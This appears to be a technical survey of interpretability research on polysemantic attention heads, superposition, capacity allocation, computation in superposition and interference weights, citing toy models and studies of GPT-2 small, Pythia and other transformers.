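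In ordinary text, the pattern is much less clear. Some examples aren't about places, and others contain only places from the same region. One apparent exception did fit the pattern. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambian features there. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, while the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. Someone who sorted the head's behavior by token would have counted this as a separate function. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does, so it is still unclear whether the head is polysemantic.

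### Successor heads and copy suppression

Researchers had already described several polysemantic heads by 2023. One head, in a four-layer transformer without MLP layers, attended to the previous token in some places and performed induction in others. In code, it also attended from one indented line to an earlier line with deeper indentation. To test each behavior, the researchers forced the head to attend to the first token of the text, only at the position where the behavior mattered. The share of prompts for which the model's most likely next token was correct fell from 93% to 25% for induction and from 100% to 4% for indentation.

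In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They defined a successor head by its weights. When the head attends to a token from an ordered series, it must boost the next member more than any other. It must do this for more than half of the tokens they tested, which included numbers, days, months and letters. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

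To see what else successor heads do, the researchers took the strongest one in Pythia-1.4B and ran the model on 128 randomly chosen passages of 512 tokens. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average and measured how much worse the prediction became. Succession, which means predicting the next member of a series, accounted for 38.2% of the loss that the head prevented. Another 28.7% fit neither succession nor the other categories, which were acronyms, copying earlier tokens, and skipping ahead to a later member of a series.

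Some of these categories may belong together. The head's weights favor all later members of a series over earlier ones, so predicting "third" after "first" probably comes from the same mechanism as succession. Acronyms are harder to include. After "Medical Research Council Technology (", the head helps predict "MR", the start of the acronym, and no obvious rule explains both this and counting. Gould and colleagues called the combination of succession and acronym prediction the cleanest example of polysemantic behavior found in a large language model up to then. It surprised them because research on superposition had led them to expect sharing between functions that never occur in the same context, whereas either a successor or an acronym can be the right prediction after a phrase such as "the First Limited Corporation".

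McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Copy Suppression*, however, that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small has one main role. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which has already occurred. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. They call this *copy suppression*. Earlier studies had seen the same head lower the correct answer's logit on narrow tasks and named it after its behavior on those tasks. Copy suppression explains those results with a single rule.

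The weights fit the rule well. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. In a simplified test of the QK circuit, the head attended most strongly to the token being predicted for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They compared the model's predictions with the original ones using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence with only copy suppression left, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the divergence when the whole direct output is replaced by its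 average, then

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%.$$

The figure was 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most. The remainder could come from other functions or from an imprecise description of this one. McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict exactly when the head suppresses a token or by how much. The percentage doesn't measure how many functions the head has, and neither does the loss recovered in causal scrubbing. But McDougall and colleagues measured it on a broad sample of text like the model's training data, so it is much better evidence of a main role than results on one task.

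*Beyond Patching* (2026) identifies the same head as one of two that drive numeric comparison. Restoring the pair had almost no effect on ten other tasks, so a researcher with only those results might call this head a comparison head. Another head, head 11 in layer 8, is harder to classify. It was most important on two tasks that require looking up an entity's attribute, and less important on two others, including numeric comparison. The study describes it as an entity–attribute reader that matters more for some tasks than others, but it's not clear how that description covers comparing numbers.

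### How many heads are polysemantic

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 90% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns a large set of directions and approximates each activation by adding up a few of them. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each attention layer, using the outputs of all its heads concatenated into a single vector, before multiplication by the output matrix $W_O$.

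This arrangement makes it possible to assign features to heads. Each learned direction $d_i$ consists of one slice per head, $d_{i,1}, d_{i,2}$ and so on, and the length of a slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

One researcher inspected the ten features with the highest share in each head and judged whether they were related. All ten seemed related in only 14 heads. The other 130 (90.3%) had at least two features that seemed unrelated.

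The estimate could be wrong in either direction. A head can have functions that don't appear in its top ten features, so even the 14 candidates may be polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher may have missed an abstract rule connecting the features in some of the other heads. For example, if a head tracks the topic of a text, its features for cooking and football may look like different functions. Sparse autoencoders make this mistake more likely because they divide broad functions into small pieces. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate features of the form "this token is next by induction", which a reader can easily recognize as one function. Recognizing the answer-selection head's features as one function would be much harder.

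The researchers checked one head without the autoencoder. The features of head 2 in layer 10 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web links. They wrote prompts for each task and removed the heads of that layer one at a time. Removing this head hurt performance the most on both tasks. This is good evidence that one of the 130 heads does unrelated jobs, but the rest of the estimate depends on one person's judgment of which features are related. GPT-2 small is also a small, old model, and no comparable count exists for a recent one.

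The same features suggested a difference between the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, which had seemed redundant. When only one token before the expected continuation matched, the first head put less than 0.3 of its attention on the expected token, but this rose to more than 0.7 for longer matches. The second head was already at about 0.7 with a single matching token. The researchers then took real text with longer matches and replaced one of the matching tokens so that only one was left. The first head's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's still averaged 0.43. Both are induction heads, but the first specializes in longer matches, while the second also handles single-token matches.

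### Functions spread over several heads

If most heads have several functions, it may be better to divide the model into units other than heads. Researchers already replace polysemantic neurons in MLP layers with a larger number of simpler features, though imperfectly, and they would like to do something similar for attention layers. An article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an attempt to train a layer of many simple heads to imitate an existing attention layer. The researchers then moved on to narrower studies.

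A neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to both cats and cars, later layers need other neurons to distinguish the two. An attention head can write along many directions, so it can put the outputs of different functions in different sets of directions, and later layers can read each output separately. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. They have not determined whether this is true of the line-width head.

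One function can also be spread over several heads. In *attention head superposition*, a layer distributes functions this way to perform more of them than it has heads. In 2023, Anthropic researchers tried to produce this in a small model by training it on patterns like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", which a single head can't represent without errors. In a simpler version with two heads, the first head promoted likely answers and the second canceled the wrong ones. The researchers concluded that this was more like an ordinary division of a task into two steps than superposition.

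In another toy model, the right answer depended on which two tokens had appeared earlier. Each of the two heads ranked the possible tokens in a fixed order and attended only to the highest-ranked one present. The rankings were roughly opposite, so between them the heads attended to both tokens. Each head then promoted every answer consistent with the token it attended to. Only the correct answer was promoted by both heads, so it stood out in the sum of their outputs even though each output was ambiguous on its own.

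It is unclear whether trained language models do anything similar. Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model of a behavior that is hard to interpret in each head alone but clear in several heads together. The heads that track line breaks in Claude Haiku 3.5 work together on a complicated task, but each makes sense on its own.

### Splitting the weights instead of the heads

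In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose a model without assuming that heads are the right units. They trained a transformer with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer, then used their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, to search for simple pieces that add up to its weight matrices.

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, $W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^T$. Each piece reads one direction of its input, $V_c$, and writes along one direction, $U_c$. In an attention layer, $U_c$ or $V_c$ can extend across all the heads. A remainder makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.
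2. Train a second network to estimate how important each piece is at each position in a text. The estimate $g_c$ runs from 0, which means that removing the piece should not affect the output, to 1, which means that the piece must stay.
3. Multiply each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, run the model with the altered weights, and penalize any change in its predictions. Some of these numbers are random. An optimization procedure chooses others to do as much damage as possible, which is the adversarial part.
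4. Penalize the importance estimates so that the model needs as few pieces as possible at each position. An additional penalty falls on pieces that the model needs often, which encourages the method to split up pieces that serve several purposes.

The third step is strict because two pieces can push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both then changes nothing, so a method that only removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together could overlook them. Removing only one does change the output, and the adversarial search looks for removals like this.

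The decomposition produced about 10,000 active pieces across 24 matrices, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position. The decomposition is approximate. Using only the pieces whose estimated importance was above zero raised the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer adversarial search could still find combinations that ruined the predictions. In some decompositions, one piece also seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

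In the model's second attention layer, one head looks like a previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query piece and one key piece that are active on nearly every token and interact most strongly at short distances in several heads, including this one. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had paid much attention to them. Removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect of this kind. The experiment is strong evidence that one mechanism produces previous-token attention in several heads at once.

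The heads may use this attention to carry different information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the residual stream subspaces that the heads read from and write to. The subspaces they read from overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less, and those they write to overlapped about as much or slightly more. The researchers consider this weak evidence that the heads mostly carry different information, perhaps because one head has too few dimensions to carry it all. Overlap near chance means little duplication, but it doesn't show that training made the heads' subspaces more distinct.

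The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together they direct attention to phrase boundaries, again in most of the heads, including the previous-token head. So that head takes part in at least two behaviors, each of which also involves other heads. Bushnaq and colleagues have not shown that the layer performs more computations than it has heads, so this does not yet meet their definition of attention head superposition.

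### Independent computations in shared heads

Nobody knows every function that the heads in a language model have to perform. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training data from several independent hidden processes. Each token reflects the state of all the processes, and the model has to track each process separately to predict the next token. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained on such data stored the state of each process in its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to the others. They did this even when the stream was much wider than necessary, with up to 480 dimensions.

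*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* finds that some attention heads specialize in one process, some combine with others to handle a single process, and some contribute to several unrelated ones. The arrangement depends on the mathematical properties of the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

The reason is that later layers read only the sum of what the heads write. If $P_n$ picks out the subspace for process $n$, the attention layer's contribution to that process at position $i$ is

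$$\sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, P_n W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $j$ over the earlier positions. Correct predictions fix this total but leave the individual terms largely free. If a process needs a contribution of 1 from the previous position, one head can supply all of it, two heads can supply 0.5 each, or one can supply 1.5 and another −0.5. Each of these also leaves room for the same heads to write something different in the subspace of another process.

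These heads are polysemantic even though the representations they work on don't overlap, so superposition in the residual stream can't be the cause. A head that looks uninterpretable may also be part of a precise computation that is visible only when the heads' outputs are added together. The researchers recover this computation with *effective subspace attention*, a measure that combines the attention patterns of all the heads with what their OV circuits write into a chosen subspace. In their experiments, the theory tells them which subspaces to choose, but in a language model researchers would first have to find them.

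## Superposition and shared capacity

The transformers trained on independent hidden processes had more dimensions than they needed, but their heads still performed several functions. The best-known explanation for polysemantic components starts from the opposite case, where a network has more features to represent than dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this case in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to analyze in detail.

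Their toy model takes a vector $x$ of $n$ features, compresses it into a smaller number $m$ of dimensions, and reconstructs an approximation $x'$ from the result:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers set each feature to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drew its value uniformly between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the matrix $W$ and the bias $b$ to minimize the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance the researchers assigned to feature $i$.

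The column $W_i$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$, and each entry of $W^T W$ is the dot product of two such directions. The diagonal entries measure how strongly each feature reaches its own output, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much it leaks into the outputs of other features. This leak is called *interference*, and each off-diagonal entry is a simple interference weight, a connection that exists only because the features share too few dimensions. When features outnumber dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so the network must either drop some features or accept interference.

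The ReLU reduces the error caused by interference. If only feature 1 is active and its direction has a negative dot product with the direction of feature 2, the second output receives a negative number, which the ReLU correctly turns into zero. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference, though it lowers the outputs of active features too. The main remaining errors occur when several features are active together, which happens less often as the features become sparser. Without the ReLU, every active feature would interfere with the others, and the network would gain nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions.

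Elhage and colleagues put 20 features into five dimensions and made each feature 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was active on every input, the network stored the five most important at right angles and ignored the rest. As the researchers made the features sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Sharing gradually spread to the most important features.

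The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. Features that never occurred together tended to interfere with each other, especially negatively, while features that always occurred together were at right angles if there was room. The successor head that also predicts acronyms seems to be an exception.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, and we can calculate it exactly. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and when active its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The two features are equally important.

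The network could store only the first feature, with $W = (1, 0)$, and reproduce it perfectly. For the second feature, the best it can do is to output the average value, $p/2$, every time. The expected squared error is then the variance of the second feature:

$$E[x_2^2] - E[x_2]^2 = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

Alternatively, it could store both features in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias. The outputs are then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, the smaller one comes out as zero, and the larger one comes out too low by the value of the smaller. Both errors therefore equal the smaller value, whose square averages 1/6. Since both features are active with probability $p^2$, the expected cost is

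$$p^2 \cdot 2 \cdot \frac{1}{6} = \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

Sharing gives a lower loss than storing one feature when $p^2/3 < p/3 - p^2/4$, or $p < 4/7$ (about 0.57). At $p = 0.05$, the loss is about 0.0160 for storing one feature and about 0.0008 for sharing, which is 19 times lower because both features are active on only one input in 400. At $p = 0.8$, sharing gives twice the loss of storing one feature. Without the ReLU, the loss from sharing would be $2p/3$, which is always higher than the loss from storing one feature.

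The exact threshold depends on the setup. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze a version where each feature is either 0 or 1 and the network outputs zero for a feature it hasn't stored. In this version, sharing works better when $p < 1/2$.

Whether two features should share a dimension depends on their relative importance as well as their sparsity. At $p = 0.05$, sharing gives a lower loss than storing either feature alone until one feature is 37.5 times as important as the other. Beyond that point, the errors that sharing causes in the more important feature outweigh the benefit of storing the less important one. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size at many combinations of sparsity and importance. The second feature was either not stored, stored in the same dimension as the first, or stored alone, with sharp boundaries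 between these outcomes.

### How a network divides its capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this trade-off into a general rule. They define the *capacity* of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that the network devotes to it:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes feature $i$ itself, so the capacity is 1 if $W_i$ is at right angles to every other direction. Any overlap makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. A feature the network doesn't store has a capacity of 0. In the example above, the two features have capacities of 1 and 0 if the network stores only the first, and 1/2 each if they share. Five features arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions have 2/5 each. The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions.

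If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for feature A than for feature B, moving some capacity from B to A would lower the total loss. At the best allocation, no such move can lower the loss, so every feature with a capacity between 0 and 1 must have the same marginal benefit. A feature with capacity 1 may have a higher marginal benefit because its capacity can't increase, and a feature with capacity 0 may have a lower one because its capacity can't decrease.

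Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each addition of capacity helps a feature less than the last. With increasing returns, concentrating capacity is always better, so every feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. Sparse features tend to have diminishing returns and dense ones increasing returns.

Scherlis and colleagues solved one case completely. The target is a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, and the network has to compute it with fewer neurons than features, each of which squares its input. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their average fourth power, $k$, is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally far from it. With the best bias, the expected loss is

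$$(k-1)\sum_i \left(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2.$$

The first sum penalizes giving a feature the wrong weight, and the second penalizes overlaps. As features become sparser, $k$ grows and the overlaps matter less by comparison. For $k > 3$, the best capacities are

$$C_i = \frac{(k-1)\,v_i/\lambda - 2}{k-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $\lambda$ is the value that makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. Features with $v_i$ above $\lambda$ get a whole dimension, and those below $2\lambda/(k-1)$ get nothing.

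If a feature is active 5% of the time and uniformly distributed around zero when active, $k$ is 36. With two dimensions and four such features of importance 10, 1, 1 and 0.01, the formula gives $\lambda \approx 1.9$. The first feature gets a dimension to itself, the next two get half a dimension each, and the last gets none. If the features were active at least 60% of the time, $k$ would be at most 3, and sharing dimensions would never be better than giving whole dimensions to the most important features.

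The rule therefore predicts both dedicated and shared dimensions in a single layer. But a dimension need not coincide with a neuron. In the quadratic network, rotating the hidden space doesn't change the output, so a feature with its own dimension can still be spread over many neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, which ties features more closely to individual neurons. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron served one feature when the features were dense, and neurons became polysemantic as the features became sparser. At intermediate levels of sparsity, some networks had both kinds of neuron. These examples are the best of 1,000 networks trained at each level of sparsity, though the typical networks were often similar.

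How many features a neuron serves can depend on the architecture. In the original toy model, features often fell into small groups at right angles to one another, so neurons could be chosen to serve only a few features each. In the quadratic network, all the features that shared capacity belonged to one large group, and each neuron would serve many of them.

The capacity rule describes the allocation with the lowest loss, which training may not reach. As Shi and colleagues point out, random initialization can make neurons polysemantic even when there is room for every feature, and weight decay can change how features share dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues derived the rule for the features in a layer, not for the functions of an attention head, so applying it to heads is an analogy.

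### From storing features to computing them

A layer must also compute new features from the ones it receives. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. A programmer would use two neurons per input, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The network had fewer neurons than that, and when the inputs were sparse, it shared neurons between them. Where a shared neuron added something unwanted to an output, another neuron could subtract at least as much, and the ReLU at the output set any negative result to zero.

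Several researchers have since worked out how far this can go by constructing weights by hand. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), consider a layer that receives many on/off features and must compute the logical AND of every pair. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it a bias of −1, so it activates only when at least two of its inputs are on. To compute A AND B, a later layer averages the neurons connected to both. If A and C are on and B is off, the few of these neurons that are also connected to C will wrongly activate. The average therefore stays close to zero as long as few inputs are on at once.

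For a fixed error and a fixed number of active inputs, the required number of neurons grows as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, far more slowly than the number of pairs. Shi and colleagues calculate that a million inputs would still require about 25 billion neurons, ignoring constant factors. A million inputs have about 500 billion pairs.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit proved a lower bound on the number of neurons needed to compute in superposition. The bound applies to an architecture that can compute any list of $d'$ ANDs, given suitable weights. A network built for one particular list may need fewer neurons. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the architecture needs at least about $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$ neurons to compute the ANDs, but a layer needs only about $\log d'$ dimensions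 to store the answers if few are true at once. For a million ANDs, that is roughly 4,500 neurons for computation and 20 dimensions for storage, ignoring constant factors. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the lower bound.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. It is also hard to tell whether a trained network has found them. Hänni and colleagues showed that the AND of every pair of inputs can be read with small error from the neurons of a wide enough layer with random weights. Decoding an AND from a trained layer therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that the network uses it.

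### The dispute over compressed computation

Much of the debate about trained networks concerns a toy model called *compressed computation*, which Braun and colleagues built in 2025 to test methods for decomposing weights. It has 50 ReLU neurons and must output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A network could use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the others. Each ignored input adds 1/6 to the loss on average when it is active, so this naive solution has an average loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, per active input. The trained network did better, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

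Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The model embeds its inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carries them straight to the output. The directions are only nearly at right angles, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. The researchers showed that training this model is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on the target

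$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the leaks. The network can therefore lower its loss by handling this unintended linear mixture, without computing any additional ReLUs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixture matrix $M$ to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat the naive solution. When they took a network trained with the mixture and continued its training without it, the loss immediately returned to the naive level. This suggests that the mixture had not merely helped training find a solution that would work without it. Using random matrices as $M$ gave a similar advantage, which grew with the size of their entries up to a point. The researchers did not fully explain the trained network. Weights they derived from $M$ alone also beat the naive solution, but had a higher loss than the trained weights.

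*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with both earlier papers, removed the residual connection, so the target contained no mixture. With the usual squared error, the network still computed only half of the functions. The network was then trained on the fourth power of the error, under which one error adds as much to the loss as 16 errors of half the size, compared with four under squared error. It now computed all 100 functions about equally well, and the naive solution had 28 times the network's loss.

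Each input activated a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another input with a set of the same size, the strongest output was always that of the second input, so the choice of neurons identifies the input. They also replaced the weights with a simple description that uses the same sets and three adjustable numbers, and the loss rose by only 13%. The network's outputs are about 19% too small, which reduces the leaks into the outputs of inactive inputs.

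The original model is therefore a poor example of computation in superposition, but the modified model appears to be a real example. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got the same kind of solution with every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8. Language models minimize neither of these losses, so the toy models don't show how much computation language models do in superposition. Some indirect evidence comes from experiments in which the same two researchers perturbed the activations of large language models. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites these experiments as evidence that the models correct errors in individual features. Hänni and colleagues rely on this kind of error correction to chain many computations together.

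### Reversing and sorting

Researchers can test the theory on algorithmic tasks by compiling a program into weights and then removing dimensions. When Lindner and colleagues compressed an "x"-counting model from 14 dimensions to 8, the markers for token positions were among the variables that ended up sharing directions. The toy model would predict this, because only one of these markers is active at a time. The variable for "this token is an x" also overlapped with the embedding of "x", but probably for a different reason, since the two carry almost the same information.

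Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, ran a similar test on programs that reverse or sort a sequence. They wanted to compare the number of features with the number of dimensions, so they first trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. They then calculated the share $p_i$ of the total activation that belongs to each of its features, and defined the number of *effective features* as

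$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Four equally active features count as four, but if one accounts for 70% of the activation and the other three for 10% each, they count as about 2.6. The measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means the layer holds more effective features than dimensions.

The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, and the sorting model has 10 effective features. Transformers that Bereska and colleagues trained from scratch on the same tasks had the same numbers. When the team compressed the models, the ratio of effective features to dimensions rose from about 0.3 toward 1 as the unused dimensions disappeared, and then stopped rising. Further compression reduced the number of effective features along with the number of dimensions, instead of packing more features into each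 dimension, and performance declined and eventually collapsed.

A likely reason is that these tasks aren't sparse. A model that reverses a sequence needs most of its variables on every input, which is like the two-feature example with a high $p$. This explanation fits the theory, but Bereska and colleagues didn't test it by making the inputs sparser. They describe the experiments as exploratory, and their count can change with the size and settings of the autoencoder. Individual features can also overlap somewhat when the ratio is at most 1, so the result doesn't conflict with what Lindner and colleagues saw.

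By contrast, Bereska and colleagues report about 20 times as many effective features as neurons in an early MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a count about half as high for the same layer, which is still far more than one feature per neuron.

### A two-head circuit for indirect objects

GPT-2 small, a general language model, works out whether John gave the drink to Mary or to himself using a circuit that passes information through several groups of attention heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on this task alone and found that one layer with two heads was enough.

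Each sequence in the simplified task consisted of a start marker, two different names, one of the two again, a second marker and the answer, as in "John Mary John" followed by "Mary". With six names and two templates, there are only 60 possible sequences. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%, while a model with two heads was always right.

The first of the two heads attends about equally to the first two names and raises the logits of both. The second attends to the repeated name and to the name that occurs only once. It raises the logit of the correct name and lowers that of the incorrect name by roughly the same amount. When the model adds the two outputs, the contributions to the incorrect name cancel and those to the correct name add up.

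Adhikari argues that circuits in broadly trained models may be overly complex because those models must handle many tasks. Comparing GPT-2 small with the tiny model gives this argument only limited support, because the two differ in size and task difficulty as well as in number of tasks. GPT-2 small has to recognize the pattern in ordinary sentences, with any names, at varying distances and among many other possible continuations, while the tiny model saw every possible sequence during training. Adhikari did not run a direct test, which would train one architecture on the same version of the task, add other tasks a few at a time, and check whether the circuit grows or its heads take on more functions.

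A network trained on a single task can also depart from the algorithm it implements, and competition between tasks can't explain those departures. For example, the second head in the tiny model writes a component along the sum of the two names, which isn't part of the simple description of that head. Weiss and colleagues trained each of their networks on one algorithm, and those networks often differed from the program.

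Shared capacity is a more plausible cause of a circuit's extra behavior when the model has many tasks and needs each one rarely. A language model has many features and functions, most of them irrelevant to any given token, and in the toy models sharing lowers the loss under these conditions. The reversal and sorting models have few features, use most of them all the time, and didn't pack in more than one effective feature per dimension. But the language model and the algorithmic models differ in so many other ways that this comparison can't separate the effect of having many tasks from the effect of needing each one rarely.

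## Interference weights

The virtual weights between features are dot products of directions, so when many features share a small space, most of these weights are nonzero, even between unrelated features.

Suppose a circuit only has to copy each of five features to its own output. A programmer would give each feature a weight of 1 to its own output and set the other 20 weights to zero. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues can represent the five features in only two dimensions by arranging them as a regular pentagon. If the directions have length 1, each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to its own output, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to two of the others, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to the remaining two. The copying algorithm uses none of these 20 extra weights, but half of them are almost as large in magnitude as the weights it does use.

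Training can't set the extra weights to zero independently, because $n$ features that pass through $m$ dimensions have $n^2$ virtual weights but only about $2nm$ numbers to adjust. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this overlap between connections *weight superposition*. The interference weights it produces are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

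These connections are a real part of the model, and an unusual input could activate them. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that the connections help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. But for a researcher who wants to know what a model has learned to do, they are mostly noise. Olah and colleagues think it is probably safe to ignore them when studying a model's alignment, though they are not fully convinced.

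### A toy model with known connections

Olah and colleagues used the toy model that compresses and reconstructs features, but treated it as a small circuit that copies each feature to its own output. It had 100 features and 20 dimensions, and each feature was active on 2% of inputs. Copying requires only the 100 virtual weights that connect a feature to itself, out of 10,000 in total. The researchers stopped training early because the result looked more like the odd weights that Anthropic had found in a one-layer language model in 2023.

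They give two definitions of an interference weight. The first splits the matrix of virtual weights $U$ into two parts:

$$U = U_{\text{ideal}} + U_{\text{interference}}.$$

The ideal weights are the ones the model would have if its features did not have to share dimensions. The second definition uses the change in loss, $\Delta L(U_{ij})$, when one virtual weight $U_{ij}$ is removed. The weight is real if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

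The two definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 1 and the compressed model's weight is 0.8, that connection contains −0.2 of interference under the first definition, while under the second the whole weight is real because removing it would do damage. It is also hard to find the ideal weights by giving a trained model more room and training it further, because the model might drop its interference weights but might also rearrange its features or learn connections it had never represented.

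The researchers trained the toy model again with a different random seed, which changes the initial weights and the training data, and compared the two sets of virtual weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not.

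The task determines the real weights but not the interference weights. Whatever the seed, every feature must reach its own output. But the task treats all the features alike, so swapping the directions of two features changes which features each one interferes with but leaves the loss the same. The seed determines which of these equally good arrangements the model learns.

In this toy model, a researcher could find most of the real weights by looking for large ones. That didn't work for some features in the 2023 language model, including one that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text. Its real weights and its apparent interference weights covered overlapping ranges of size. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, that has to compute

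$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v).$$

The matrix $A$ contains the true connections, and $v$ is −0.1 for every output. The features form eight groups of 16, and $A$ connects features only within a group. About 10% of the possible connections within each group exist, with strengths between 0 and 1. That makes about 205 true connections among 16,384 virtual weights.

In the second model, real and interference weights overlapped in size. A real connection can be weak because the task needs only a weak one, while the size of an interference weight depends on how closely two directions happen to line up. The researchers had to search for settings that produced this overlap, and they found none where all the features they wanted to reproduce lasted until training converged. The model therefore shows that overlap is possible, but not how common it is.

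The model may hardly ever use some of its largest interference weights. Olah and colleagues trained another toy model on two sets of 100 features, and never activated both sets on the same input. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some of those between sets were very large and negative. These weights didn't increase the training loss because the features they connect are never active together.

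*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) tested whether removing interference weights improves the 128-feature model. Its method learns a score for each virtual weight. At each training step, it picks at random how many weights to keep, mostly removes the lowest-scoring ones, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Keeping only the highest-scoring weights brought the loss below that of the complete model. This is stronger evidence than removing one weight at a time, because weights can interact. The researchers could reliably reproduce the original model's behavior only by freezing the matrix that compresses the features, so their version could not learn better directions for its inputs.

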